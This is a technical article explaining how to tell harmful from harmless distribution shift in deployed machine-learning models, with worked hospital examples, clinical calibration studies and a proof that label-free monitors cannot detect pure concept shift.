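# Telling harmful distribution shift from harmless input change in deployed models

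## Distribution shift, model error and the monitoring problem

Distribution shift is any difference between the data developers tested a machine-learning model on and the data it receives in use. It can happen because a population changes, a hospital buys new equipment, or a database field starts arriving empty. Some shifts make a model's predictions worse. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023), Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict whether a person has a job. Its predictions were correct for 70% of people there and 61% of people in Maryland. Many other shifts leave predictions as good as before or improve them, and raising an alarm for each of those wastes time and money. Monitoring a deployed model therefore consists largely of telling harmful shifts from harmless ones.

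In the usual setting, a team has trained a model, $f$, and now leaves it fixed. The team has measured the model's error on a labeled sample, a set of inputs whose true outcomes (labels) it knows. The source is the distribution from which that sample came. The target is the distribution of the inputs that arrive after deployment, typically as a stream that the team divides into daily or weekly batches. Labels for these inputs come late or never. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, note that a bank may learn of a fraud only through an investigation, a customer's report or a later chargeback, and that a lender waits months to see a default. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) adds the medical case, where labels are expensive or require human work, and where a model that predicts events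 far ahead may have no labels at all when somebody wants to check it.

So engineers monitor the inputs they do have and track how far each feature (each measured quantity in an input) has drifted. Leest and colleagues regard this as a weak proxy for lost performance. A failed database join that blanks a whole group of columns may hardly affect performance, while a short delay in refreshing another feature may reduce it substantially.

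### Kinds of shift

If $X$ is the input and $Y$ is the outcome, covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs, $P(X)$, while the relation between input and outcome, $P(Y \mid X)$, stays the same. Label shift is a change in the frequency of the outcomes, $P(Y)$, while the inputs typical of each outcome, $P(X \mid Y)$, stay the same. For example, more patients might have flu during a flu season, but with the usual symptoms. Concept shift is a change in $P(Y \mid X)$.

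Concept shift can occur without any change in the inputs. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) gives the example of a class defined as all cases whose value on some scale exceeds a limit. Raising the limit turns some positives into negatives, although the population has not changed. Concept shift can also occur together with an input change. Leest and colleagues describe a music-streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. When a join fails, the pipeline records zero activity for users who listen every day. This changes the recorded inputs, and it also makes a recorded zero a weaker sign that a user will leave, since many of the users who now have one are at no special risk of leaving.

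These categories overlap. By Bayes' rule, a change in how common an outcome is will generally also change the probability of that outcome at a given input, so most label shifts are also concept shifts. Real shifts also don't have to fit a single type. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, point out that during an epidemic the prevalence of a disease may change while mutations and partly effective drugs change its symptoms. They argue that the decision to raise an alarm should depend on whether a shift does harm rather than on its type.

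### Error as an average over inputs

To say what harm is, one needs a loss function, which assigns a number to each prediction given the true outcome. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The model's risk on a distribution is its expected loss there, and with this simple loss the risk is the error rate. Now let $r_S(x)$ be the expected loss at one particular input $x$ under the source, and $r_T(x)$ the same under the target. If $p_S(x)$ and $p_T(x)$ are the frequencies of that input, then

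$$R_S = \sum_x p_S(x)\, r_S(x), \qquad R_T = \sum_x p_T(x)\, r_T(x).$$

Target risk, in other words, is the average of the error at each input, weighted by how often that input turns up in deployment. Subtracting one from the other, and adding and taking away $\sum_x p_T(x)\, r_S(x)$, gives

$$R_T - R_S = \sum_x \left[p_T(x) - p_S(x)\right] r_S(x) \;+\; \sum_x p_T(x)\left[r_T(x) - r_S(x)\right].$$

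The first sum is the effect of the model receiving different inputs, and the second is the effect of it doing better or worse on the same inputs. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) uses this split and calls the two parts covariate shift and outcome shift. An input monitor measures the size of $p_T - p_S$. But that difference enters the risk only after being multiplied by $r_S(x)$, and it is not the cause of the second sum. These two facts explain most of the problems with input monitoring.

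The split breaks down where the target contains inputs that never occur in the source. There $r_S(x)$ has no definite value, and *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of concept shift is then ill-defined. Cai and colleagues avoid this by comparing $r_S$ and $r_T$ only over a shared distribution, which puts most weight on inputs common in both places. Their version has three terms, which correspond to three possible problems with the employment model. If Maryland has more people of the kind the model already found hard in West Virginia, the remedy is to reweight the old training data. If people with the same demographics have different chances of a job in the two states, the remedy is to collect new labels or better features. If Maryland has groups that are rare in West Virginia and the model does badly on them, the remedy is to survey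 those groups.

### An example with three cases

In this invented example, a hospital runs a classifier on its scans. Type A scans make up 90% of the total, and the classifier gets 4% of them wrong. The other 10% are type B scans, which are harder, and it gets 24% of them wrong. Its overall error rate is therefore $0.9 \times 4\% + 0.1 \times 24\% = 6\%$. Three things then happen, separately.

| | Share of type B | Error on type A | Error on type B | Total error |
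|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 10% | 4% | 24% | 6% |
| Case 1: a new scanner changes the images | 10% | 4% | 24% | 6% |
| Case 2: type B becomes more common | 30% | 4% | 24% | 10% |
| Case 3: same images, more errors on type A | 10% | 9% | 24% | 10.5% |

In case 1, every image differs from those in the labeled sample, for example in brightness and grain, but the error stays the same. In case 2, the classifier is as accurate on each type as before, but it meets the hard type three times as often, and the first sum of the formula accounts for the whole 4-point increase in error. In case 3, the images have the same distribution as before, but the right answer for some of them has changed, perhaps because doctors have revised a diagnostic criterion, and the second sum accounts for the whole 4.5-point increase. Case 3 is the most damaging, and no monitor that receives only inputs and model outputs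 can distinguish it from normal operation.

Failures like case 3 are easy to produce in simulation. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) weakened one input's influence on the outcome in 20 steps and, at each step, compared the new data with the old using two standard drift measures. On the two variables directly involved, neither measure detected a change at any step, although the classifier's precision (the share of its positive calls that are correct) fell substantially. When the comparison covered all 22 inputs, one measure gave scattered alerts, but these also appeared at zero drift and were unrelated to the size of the drift.

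### Why an input change can be harmless

We assume for now that the error at each input does not change, so only the first sum matters. An input change can then be harmless in three ways.

The changed feature may not affect the model's output. This is true in case 1 if the classifier gives the same answer whatever the brightness of the image. For the change to be harmless, the outcome must also not depend on the feature once the rest of the input is given. If brightness carried diagnostic information that the classifier didn't use, the classifier's error could change even though its answers stayed the same.

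Cases may also move between regions where the model has the same error rate. If the hospital starts to receive more of one variety of type A and less of another, and the classifier errs on 4% of both, the total error rate does not change, however different the two varieties look. *Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (2025) mentions the most common case, data that lie far from the decision boundary (the surface at which the model switches from one answer to another) and on the correct side of it. Such points can move a long way without changing the error rate.

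Inputs may also shift toward easier cases, which lowers error. If type B shrank from 10% of the scans to 5%, total error would drop to 5%, but an input monitor with enough data would still report the change.

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) point out in *When to Trust a PFN* that when the input fully determines the outcome, the model is either right or wrong on each input, so accuracy can change only if probability mass moves into or out of the region where the model is wrong. Shifts that stay outside that region do not affect accuracy, but a monitor that measures change over the whole input space detects them too.

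### Simulated shifts, benign and harmful

Podkopaev and Ramdas built two small simulations of benign shift, one of them a covariate shift. Its source inputs are spread evenly over a unit square, and the outcome is 1 (apart from a little noise) outside a quarter circle of radius one half around one corner, and 0 inside it. On the target, each coordinate follows a Beta(1,2) distribution, which crowds the points towards that corner. These densities put about 20% of the source points and about 48% of the target points inside the quarter circle. Any reasonable test would detect a change this large. But the rule that assigns outcomes is the same, so a model that has learned the boundary well from the source will also do well on the target.

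In their label shift example, the inputs of each class form a round Gaussian cloud with unit variance, one centred at $(-2,0)$ and the other at $(2,0)$, and the share of class 1 falls from 70% to 30%. The clouds hardly overlap, so the best possible classifier on the source has an error of about 2.1% before the shift and 3.0% after it. Most operators would ignore such a small increase, so definitions of harm include a tolerance, which is the increase in risk over the source that the operator accepts in advance. A shift is harmful if it raises risk by more than the tolerance, and benign otherwise.

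Podkopaev and Ramdas then moved the centres to $(-1,0)$ and $(1,0)$, so that the clouds overlap heavily, and found that label shift can lower error as well as raise it. This is because overall error is again an average, this time over classes: $(1-\pi)\,e_0 + \pi\, e_1$, where $e_0$ and $e_1$ are the classifier's error on each class and $\pi$ is the target share of class 1. If class 1 makes up 25% of cases in the source, the best classifier there predicts the common class more often, and errs on about 6% of class 0 and 33% of class 1, or 12.7% overall. Its error falls to about 8.7% if class 1 drops to 10% of cases, and rises to about 26% if class 1 grows to 75%. If the source is split evenly between the classes, the best classifier errs equally on both, so label shift doesn't change its error.

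A covariate shift can be harmful even when the rule behind the outcomes stays the same. Another simulation by Podkopaev and Ramdas has half the points in a cluster at the origin and half around a circle of radius 1, with the outcome depending only on distance from the origin. On the source, the outer points fill only a third of the circle, an arc on the right-hand side. Logistic regression, which can only draw straight lines, finds one that separates this arc from the cluster very well. On the target, the outer points go all the way round, and most of them lie on the wrong side of the line. A cut halfway between the centre and the circle would misclassify roughly a third of all target points. The model was wrong about the regions where those points lie from the start, but the source sample had almost no points there to reveal the error.

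### What an alarm is evidence for

Most monitors use a hypothesis test, a rule for deciding from a sample whether to reject a default claim called the null hypothesis. In a two-sample test, the null hypothesis is that source and target have the same distribution. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis were true. The analyst rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value falls below a significance level chosen beforehand, often 0.05.

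A tiny p-value is strong evidence that two datasets differ, but no evidence that the difference is harmful. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) found a shift between the training and test sets of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, although the two sets supposedly come from one random split. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. The test gave a p-value of $2.7 \times 10^{-10}$, far below the threshold of $6.3 \times 10^{-5}$, which was already corrected for the number of comparisons, but the paper's own check for damage to the classifier rated the shift harmless. The paper also deliberately created a shift in COIL-100, a set of photographs of objects on a turntable, by using one half of the viewing angles as source and the other half as target. The tests correctly detected the difference, but the classifier's accuracy did not suffer.

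A monitor for harm needs a different null hypothesis, namely that target risk does not exceed source risk by more than the tolerance. Podkopaev and Ramdas test this hypothesis, and *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) does the same, with source risk as the benchmark. The false-alarm rate is then the probability of an alarm when there is no harmful shift, and power is the probability of an alarm when there is one. Both matter, since a monitor that never raises an alarm has a perfect false-alarm rate and no power. A two-sample test at the 5% significance level limits alarms to 5% only when there is no shift at all. In case 1, given enough scans, it will raise an alarm almost every time. These alarms correctly reject the test's null hypothesis of no shift, but they are false alarms for the hospital.

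Nguyen and colleagues measured how often this happens, using two pretrained models for tabular data, 14 datasets, and 15 existing detectors that need no deployment labels. They counted a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than about 4.8 points, which made seven of the shifts benign. Several detectors with high power on the harmful shifts, including one that scores inputs by their distance from the nearest training points, raised alarms on nearly everything. On the Adult Income dataset, 12 of the 15 detectors raised an alarm on practically every batch, and these alarms are false at any tolerance because the shift raises accuracy by 9.4 points. Some of the other benign labels depend on the threshold. Accuracy falls by 4.4 points on the Bank Marketing dataset and 4.5 on CelebA, so an operator with a slightly smaller tolerance would have wanted those alarms.

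## Choosing the error measure and the tolerated loss

An operator has to choose a loss, the population and period over which to average it, and a tolerance before the word "harmful" has a definite meaning. A hospital might care about all wrong readings in a month, or about missed diagnoses in patients under 50 over a year, and one of these can get worse while the other improves.

### The harm hypotheses

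In symbols, with $\varepsilon \ge 0$ as the tolerance, the hypotheses that Podkopaev and Ramdas test are

$$H_0: R_T \le R_S + \varepsilon \qquad \text{against} \qquad H_1: R_T > R_S + \varepsilon.$$

This is the absolute form. It suits error rates, because each additional percentage point of error means one more wrong answer per hundred cases, whatever the starting level.

The relative form replaces the limit with $(1+\varepsilon)R_S$. It suits models that are rarely wrong, because an absolute tolerance of 2 percentage points would let a model that errs on 0.1% of cases become wrong 21 times as often. It also suits measures whose units mean little to most people, such as the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1).

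A fixed ceiling ignores the source risk and tests whether $R_T \le c$, for example by issuing a warning once accuracy falls below 80%. This makes sense when the limit is set by a contract, a regulator, or the error rate of the people who would do the work without the model. But under an 8% ceiling, a model's error rate can rise from 2% to almost 8% without an alarm.

The absolute and relative forms need an estimate of the source risk, which has its own error. If a classifier gets 6% of 2,000 labeled scans wrong, the 95% confidence interval for its error rate runs from about 5% to 7%. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore compare the target risk with an upper confidence bound on the source risk, which guards against false alarms but in effect raises the tolerance. The size of the increase depends on the bound. At a confidence level of 97.5%, Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes only that each loss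 lies between 0 and 1, adds 3 percentage points to the 6%, while an exact binomial bound adds about 1.1.

Their method also requires a bounded loss. The logarithmic loss has no upper limit, so a single confident mistake can raise the average by any amount, and we cannot tell from a finite sample how far the observed average is from the true one.

Since $H_0$ includes every tolerated shift, a test has to keep its false-alarm rate low for all of them, not just for no shift. *Anytime-Valid Evidence for Prespecified Predictive Corrections* (2026) points out that a test of an actionable shift against the unshifted source would also react to acceptable changes. Suppose a quantity follows a normal distribution with known variance, and the operator tolerates a rise of 2 units in its mean but wants to act on a rise of 3. A test that compares the likelihood of a 3-unit rise with that of no rise will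 on average gather evidence for an alarm whenever the true rise is above 1.5, so it will react to a tolerated rise of 1.8. Comparing 3 units with 2 instead moves this threshold to 2.5.

The averaging period matters because target risk changes over time. Podkopaev and Ramdas use the running risk, the average over all deployment data so far, and count a shift as harmful if this average exceeds the limit at any time. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* does the same. The running risk responds slowly to change. If a classifier errs on 6% of scans for 300 days and on 10% after that, its running risk takes another 300 days to reach 8%. An average over the latest month responds faster, but it uses fewer labels, and a seasonal change can look like a lasting one.

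### One shift under several measures

Many clinical models output a risk rather than a yes or no, and researchers judge them on two properties. Discrimination is how well the model ranks people, usually measured by the AUROC (also called the c-statistic). This is the probability that a randomly chosen person who has the event received a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not. Calibration is whether the predicted risks match the observed frequencies. For example, about 10 in 100 people with a predicted risk of 10% should have the event. Halving every prediction of a well-calibrated model leaves the AUROC unchanged, but the predicted risks are then about half the observed frequencies.

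In practice, models often lose calibration while keeping their discrimination. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017) compared seven regression and machine-learning methods for predicting hospital-acquired acute kidney injury and death within 30 days of admission to US veterans' hospitals. All seven kept their discrimination but increasingly overestimated risk as event rates fell. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) gives figures for the kidney models, which Davis and coauthors trained on admissions from 2003 and followed to 2012. The AUROC stayed at roughly 0.75 while the incidence of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. The 2023 paper also describes a larger gap between predicted and observed risk in EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. Over 317,292 operations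 in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, observed mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8% while the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. The AUROC showed no systematic decline.

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four deployed systems in one healthcare organization and found the same pattern within months. In the first six months of a system that predicts transfer to intensive care within 24 hours, AUROC went from 0.82 to 0.81, but the calibration slope fell from 1.01 to 0.88, and later to 0.71. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme. At 0.71, with no other miscalibration, a predicted risk of 10% corresponds to a true risk of about 17%, and a predicted 90% to about 83%. Calibration does not always degrade first, though. A system that used medical images lost more discrimination than the others, as its AUROC fell from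 0.86 to 0.79, so monitoring calibration alone would not have been enough either.

Whether lost calibration does harm depends on how people use the output. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of a doctor who suggests a biopsy when the risk of high-grade prostate cancer is at least 10%. If the model overestimates risk, many patients will have needless biopsies. But if a clinic always calls in the 10% of patients with the highest scores, a uniform overestimate doesn't change who is called in. *Validation, Calibration and Transparency, More than Accuracy* similarly notes that a model with good discrimination and poor calibration can still rank patients for review, but can't support a rule that treats a predicted 0.3 as a 30% risk.

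Decision curve analysis tries to measure the effect on decisions directly. It computes the net benefit of acting on everyone whose predicted risk is at least $p$:

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{N} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{N}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $N$ is the number of patients. The fraction $p/(1-p)$ is an exchange rate. A doctor who acts from a risk of 10% upwards is treating one case found as worth nine needless interventions. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) used this measure on models from two German hospitals. Calibration had shifted for sepsis and delirium, the AUROC had not changed significantly, and neither had the net benefit at the thresholds of interest. By that measure the calibration shift was benign. The evidence is fairly weak for sepsis, which affected only about 2% of patients, since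 a test on so few cases can easily miss a real difference.

Error rates can hide as much as the AUROC does. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) studied a score that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to predict hospitalization or death within 90 days, and counted the top tenth of scores as high risk. The first four rows of this table contain their figures. The other rows are calculated from them, assuming that one missed case is as bad as nine needless flags.

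| Per 100 veterans | Scores from 2016 | Scores from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| High risk, had the event | 1.82 | 1.42 |
| High risk, no event | 8.17 | 8.57 |
| Not high risk, had the event | 1.94 | 1.54 |
| Not high risk, no event | 88.05 | 88.45 |
| Wrong classifications | 10.11 | 10.11 |
| Cost of errors, in needless flags | 25.6 | 22.4 |
| Net benefit, in cases found | 0.91 | 0.47 |

The error rate did not change. The share of veterans who had the event fell from 3.76% to 2.97%, but the score still flagged a tenth of all veterans, so the drop in missed cases was offset by an equal rise in healthy people flagged. The weighted error, which counts a missed case more heavily than a false alarm, fell because there were fewer cases to miss. Net benefit, which uses the same weighting, fell by almost half because the flags found fewer people who needed help. An operator who wants to know whether the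 model's mistakes are doing more harm would call this shift an improvement, but one who wants to know whether the flags are still worth acting on would call it harmful.

Kolla and colleagues found that the share of flagged veterans who had the event fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, and they estimate 18,288 additional false positives. They recommend choosing the measure based on how the score is used. This means using the share of flags that are correct where the danger is unnecessary treatment, and the share of cases found where the score decides who gets a palliative care visit.

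### Setting the tolerance from costs

Once the loss is fixed, costs can set the tolerance. Suppose the model handles $N$ cases before the next scheduled review, an error costs $c$ on average, and an intervention costs $K$, including the investigation, new labels and retraining. If risk has risen by $\Delta$ and the intervention would undo the whole rise, it pays for itself when $N c \Delta > K$. The break-even point is therefore

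$$\varepsilon = \frac{K}{N c}.$$

The hospital's classifier gets 6% of its scans wrong. If it processes 10,000 scans between reviews, an error costs \$200 in repeat scans and delayed treatment, and an intervention costs \$40,000, then the tolerance is $40{,}000 / (10{,}000 \times 200) = 0.02$, or 2 percentage points, and the ceiling on the error rate is 8%. Under this ceiling, the new scanner in case 1 is benign, while cases 2 and 3, with error rates of 10% and 10.5%, are harmful.

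If the error rate rises by 1 point and the hospital intervenes, it spends \$40,000 to avoid \$20,000 of losses. If it overlooks case 2, it loses \$80,000 to save \$40,000. If the rise is near 2 points, either mistake costs little, so the hospital doesn't need to know the tolerance precisely. How much evidence to require before acting is a separate choice, which also depends on how often harmful shifts occur.

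The formula is sensitive to its assumptions. A clinic with 1,000 scans between reviews would get a tolerance of 20 points, which doctors would not accept. Either the \$200 leaves out much of the harm to patients, or the clinic needs a fixed ceiling set on medical grounds. The break-even point doubles if retraining would recover only half of the lost accuracy, which is a real possibility in case 2, where the classifier simply receives more of the hard scans.

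The tolerated loss is smaller when the remedy is cheaper, and the remedy's cost depends on what has gone wrong. In a Polish registry of intensive-care patients, *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* found that the overall level of a model's predicted risks had moved away from the observed death rate, but the model still ranked patients about as well as before and its calibration slope stayed near 1. Re-estimating the baseline risk can correct this "level drift" without a new model. If this repair cost \$10,000, the hospital's tolerated loss would be half a point.

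Sometimes nobody knows how the harm of a missed case compares with the harm of a false alarm. Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026), in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, tested a score built on 2015 data against four later US surveys. Its AUROC stayed between 0.852 and 0.860, but it overestimated average risk in three of the four. They had no cost ratio, so they did no decision curve analysis. Before comparing ways to update the score, they defined close calibration as a slope between 0.90 and 1.10 and an intercept (the overall offset of predictions on the log-odds scale) within 0.10 of zero. They calculated that an offset of 0.10 changes a predicted risk of 10% to 10.9% or 9.1%, and noted that even this could change who gets a referral. The rule has not been clinically validated, but expressing it as a change in predicted risk at least lets a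 clinician object to it.

### Small groups inside the average

A tolerance on the average does little to protect small groups. Suppose the error rate rises from 5% to 50% for 1% of cases and stays the same for the rest. The average rises by $0.01 \times 45 = 0.45$ points, well within the hospital's 2-point tolerance. Even if the model got every case in that group wrong, the average would rise by only 0.95 points. If a group makes up a share $w$ of cases, its error rate must rise by $2/w$ points to raise the average by 2. With a starting error rate of 5%, the model can therefore get every case wrong in any group smaller than about 2.1% of cases without breaching the tolerance.

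A model's performance in larger groups can also drift away from its average. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) trained models on 2013 data to predict complications after surgery and followed them for ten years. The study used 1.7 million operations in all, about 9% of them on women. The pneumonia model's calibration got worse for men and stayed stable for women, which narrowed the calibration gap between the sexes, but the accuracy gap widened. The model's accuracy also fell faster for Black patients than for white patients. Updates triggered by monitoring calibration in the whole population improved accuracy for both Black and white patients but did not close the gap between them.

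The remedy is to test the harm hypotheses separately for each group that matters, with its own tolerance, and to choose the groups in advance, because every additional test adds a chance of a false alarm. The amount of data limits how strict the tolerances can be. A group that makes up 1% of the hospital's 10,000 scans has 100 scans, and an observed error rate of 5% on 100 scans has a margin of about 4 points either way. The hospital couldn't reliably detect a 2-point rise in that group before the next review, but with a tolerance of 10 points it would detect the jump to 50%.

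## What monitoring without labels cannot detect

In case 3 of the hospital example, the classifier's error rate rises from 6% to 10.5% while the images stay the same. A label-free monitor uses inputs and model outputs but no true outcomes, so it is no more likely to detect this change than to raise a false alarm. This can be proved for any label-free monitor.

### The proof

Call the hospital as it was at validation world A, and the hospital in case 3 world B. Scans arrive with the same distribution in both worlds, and only the relation between scan and diagnosis differs. The monitor has the labeled source sample $D$, the new scans $X_1, \dots, X_n$, the classifier's outputs on them, and perhaps some random numbers $U$. The outputs add nothing, since anyone with the classifier can compute them from the scans. The hospital collected $D$ before the worlds diverged. So the alarm is some function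 $\phi(D, X_1, \dots, X_n, U)$, equal to 1 for an alarm and 0 for silence, and everything inside the brackets has the same joint distribution in both worlds. Therefore

$$P_B(\phi = 1) = P_A(\phi = 1).$$

The left side is the monitor's power against case 3, and the right side is its false-alarm rate when nothing has changed. A monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate therefore has 5% power against case 3, however many scans it sees. Using confidence scores or a second model trained on the source doesn't help, because both are part of $\phi$. If the hospital tests a fresh batch every month at this rate, the probability of at least one alarm in a year is $1 - 0.95^{12}$, or about 46%. This probability is the same whether nothing has changed or case 3 has occurred, so an alarm is no evidence for case 3.

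The argument also works when the inputs change. Let world A be case 1, in which a new scanner alters every image harmlessly, and let world B have the same scanner plus the extra errors of case 3. A monitor that correctly raises no alarm about the scanner in world A will also raise none in world B.

Without further assumptions, unlabeled data can't bound the classifier's error rate. The correct labels could match its output on every new scan or on none, so any error rate from 0% to 100% is compatible with the data.

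The proof requires that nothing the monitor receives depends on the new outcomes. Doctors' corrections, patients' complaints and some input features do depend on them, so they act as partial or late labels. For example, if a lending model uses the number of missed payments, its inputs will shift some time after borrowers become less reliable.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, state the limit that applies to estimating accuracy rather than to raising alarms. Suppose we know the source distribution and the distribution of target inputs perfectly. By their Proposition 1, without assumptions about the classifier, this knowledge determines its target accuracy if and only if it also determines $P_T(Y \mid X)$, the relation between input and outcome on the target. If two such relations fit what we know, some classifier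 will have a different accuracy under each. Their corollary is that no single method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift.

A result in the appendix to the paper by Nguyen and colleagues implies the same limit. They define a batch as "in-distribution" if its inputs come from the source distribution of inputs, and they prove that their label-free detector, CALD, raises an alarm on such a batch with probability at most $\alpha + 1/(K+1)$, where $\alpha$ is the significance level and $K$ the number of calibration batches. With the 5% level and 50 batches of their main experiments, that is about 7%. A batch from case 3 fits this definition, so the bound on false alarms also limits the detector's power on case 3.

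They then tested this on ten datasets by leaving the inputs alone and reassigning the classes, so that, for example, every case of one class counted as another. The model's accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points. They scored the detector by AUROC, here the probability that it rates a shifted batch as more suspicious than an unshifted one. On nine datasets, AUROC stayed within 0.03 of its value with no shift. On the tenth, Covertype, it rose from 0.57 to 0.79 because their sampling slightly disturbed the inputs. The experiment used only two random seeds, but the proof already predicts the result, and the experiment is mainly useful for showing how easily an accidental input change can look like successful detection. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) found the same in two application domains, where pure concept shift changed none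 of its label-free measures in any time window.

### Assumptions that restore some detection

To learn anything about target error from unlabeled data, the operator has to rule out some of the possible worlds by assumption.

One option is to assume covariate shift, so that the error at each input stays the same. The operator can then reweight the labeled source cases to match the target inputs:

$$R_T = \sum_x p_S(x)\,\frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}\, r_S(x).$$

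This works only if every target input can also occur in the source.

Another option is to assume label shift, under which a yes-or-no classifier keeps its error rates on the two classes, $e_0$ and $e_1$. If $\pi$ is the unknown share of class 1 in the target data, the classifier assigns a share $q = (1-\pi)e_0 + \pi(1-e_1)$ of target cases to class 1. The operator can observe $q$, solve for $\pi$, and compute the new error rate, $(1-\pi)e_0 + \pi e_1$.

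The two assumptions can imply different error rates for the same data. In the earlier example of two overlapping clouds, class 1 makes up 25% of the source and the best classifier has an error rate of 12.7%. If the target inputs now look like a mixture of 25% from the first cloud and 75% from the second, the error rate is 26.0% under label shift. Under covariate shift, reweighting the source errors gives 18.0%. With a tolerance of 10 points, the shift is harmful if it is label shift and benign if it is covariate shift, and we cannot determine which it is from unlabeled data, however much we have. Garg and colleagues use the general form of this example, with two bell curves in any unequal proportions, and show that the two error rates differ for every classifier.

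Unlabeled data can sometimes refute an assumption about the type of shift. Label shift implies that the target inputs are a mixture of the source classes, so a new cluster of inputs that matches none of those classes would rule it out. But target data that pass this check may still have shifted in another way. Covariate shift can't be checked like this, because any distribution of inputs over the same range is compatible with it. Knowledge of how the data arise, which a causal graph can record, is a better reason to prefer one assumption than the unlabeled data.

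A third option is to assume a limit on how complicated the true relation between input and outcome can be. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, train a second, simple classifier to agree with the deployed one on source inputs and disagree with it as much as possible on target inputs. The gap between the two disagreement rates is how much worse the deployed model would do on the target if the second classifier were always correct. They assume that the true relation gives a gap no larger than this one, which gives an upper bound on target error. They reason that if no simple rule that fits the source would make the model bad on the target, the model is more likely to be good there than the true relation is to be very complex.

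This assumption helps with target inputs that the source hardly covers, but not with case 3. Rosenfeld and Garg use a single true labeling for source and target, so if the inputs don't change, the error can't change. They also say that bounding error under distribution shift is impossible without assumptions, and that their main assumption is equivalent to the bound, apart from sampling error. Checking the assumption for a particular shift therefore means checking the bound, which requires target labels.

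The bound reportedly held almost every time on a wide range of image benchmarks. But images are a favourable case, because people label the same picture in much the same way wherever it comes from.

### How common concept shift is

How much monitoring without labels misses seems to depend on the kind of data. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024) contrasts computer vision, where input changes dominate because human labels are consistent across images, with tabular data, where important variables are often missing and changes in the relation between input and outcome are common. The paper tests ways of adapting to such changes on 7,650 natural shifts between places, built from three census datasets on income, mobility and public health coverage.

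*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang, Cui and Namkoong, 2023) provides the most direct evidence of how common concept shift, a change in $P(Y \mid X)$, is. It examined natural shifts in five tabular datasets, using 86,000 model configurations, and found that concept shift was the most prevalent type. This is a problem for label-free monitors of credit, insurance or hospital records. But many of these shifts are between places, such as from one US state to another. A monitor usually follows one population over time, and concept shift could well be less frequent in that setting. A label-free monitor can't measure that frequency in its own deployment, since it would miss the cases that need counting.

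Missing variables explain much of the shift that monitoring without labels cannot detect. Cai and colleagues created the shift in their employment example by leaving education out of the data. People in Maryland tend to be more educated than people in West Virginia, and education affects employment, so two people with identical records have different chances of a job in the two states. With education in the data, much of this concept shift becomes an ordinary input change. A new model trained on West Virginia data that included education was 70% accurate in Maryland, up from 61%. Whether a team can detect a shift without labels can therefore depend on which variables it records.

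### Splitting a performance drop into its parts

Once some target labels are available, the operator can ask how much of a drop in performance comes from the inputs and how much from the outcomes. Cai and colleagues compare errors over a shared distribution, with density

$$c(x) \propto \frac{p_S(x)\,p_T(x)}{p_S(x)+p_T(x)},$$

which is large only where both source and target have many cases. Writing $E_S$, $E_C$ and $E_T$ for averages over source, shared and target inputs, they split the drop into

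$$R_T - R_S = \underbrace{E_C[r_S] - E_S[r_S]}_{\text{inputs}} + \underbrace{E_C[r_T - r_S]}_{\text{outcomes}} + \underbrace{E_T[r_T] - E_C[r_T]}_{\text{inputs}}.$$

Suppose cases 2 and 3 happen at the hospital together. Type B scans rise from 10% to 30% of the total, and the error on type A rises from 4% to 9%. The formula for $c$ gives a shared distribution with 84% type A and 16% type B.

| Inputs | Errors at each input | Average error |
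|---|---|---|
| Source | Source | 6.0% |
| Shared | Source | 7.2% |
| Shared | Target | 11.4% |
| Target | Target | 13.5% |

The total rise of 7.5 points consists of an outcome part of 4.2 points and two input parts of 1.2 and 2.1. The simpler two-part split from the first section assigns 3.5 points to outcomes and 4.0 to inputs, because it averages the change in errors over the target inputs instead of the shared ones. Both splits are correct, so an operator should quote the size of a part only with the distribution used to calculate it.

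Cai and colleagues estimate the parts by training an auxiliary classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. With equal sample sizes, each labeled source case is weighted by its estimated probability of coming from the target, and each labeled target case by its estimated probability of coming from the source. Cases that could have come from either sample count for more than cases that clearly belong to one. The weighted averages of the losses estimate the two middle rows of the table, and the unweighted averages estimate the top and bottom rows. This method needs far fewer target labels than training a new model.

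The method was tested on shifts whose cause was known. When the employment model was trained only on people aged up to 25 and applied to the general population, the split attributed most of the drop to inputs that were rare in the source. Training on more people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When young people were merely overrepresented in the training data, the split attributed more of the drop to the first input part, and reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

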